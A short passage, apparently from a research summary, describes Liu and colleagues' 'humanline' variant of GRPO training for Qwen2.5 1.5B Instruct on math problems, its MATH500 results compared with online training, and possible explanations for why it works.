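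For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct with GRPO. Ordinary online training sampled new solutions at every step. Sampling 64 times as many solutions every 64 steps gave significantly worse results, but the humanline variant closed the gap in reward within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, the humanline variant solved 59.3% of the MATH500 test problems, the same as online training. Syncing at every step made this model collapse, so they used k between 12 and 24.

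A program checked the solutions, so no one's perception of probability affected the rewards. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may still be useful because the model reasons in human language, but they acknowledge that prospect theory may not apply to language models. A simpler explanation for both tasks is that regularly updating the reference model lets training keep making progress, while clipping prevents individual tokens from causing large, unstable changes.
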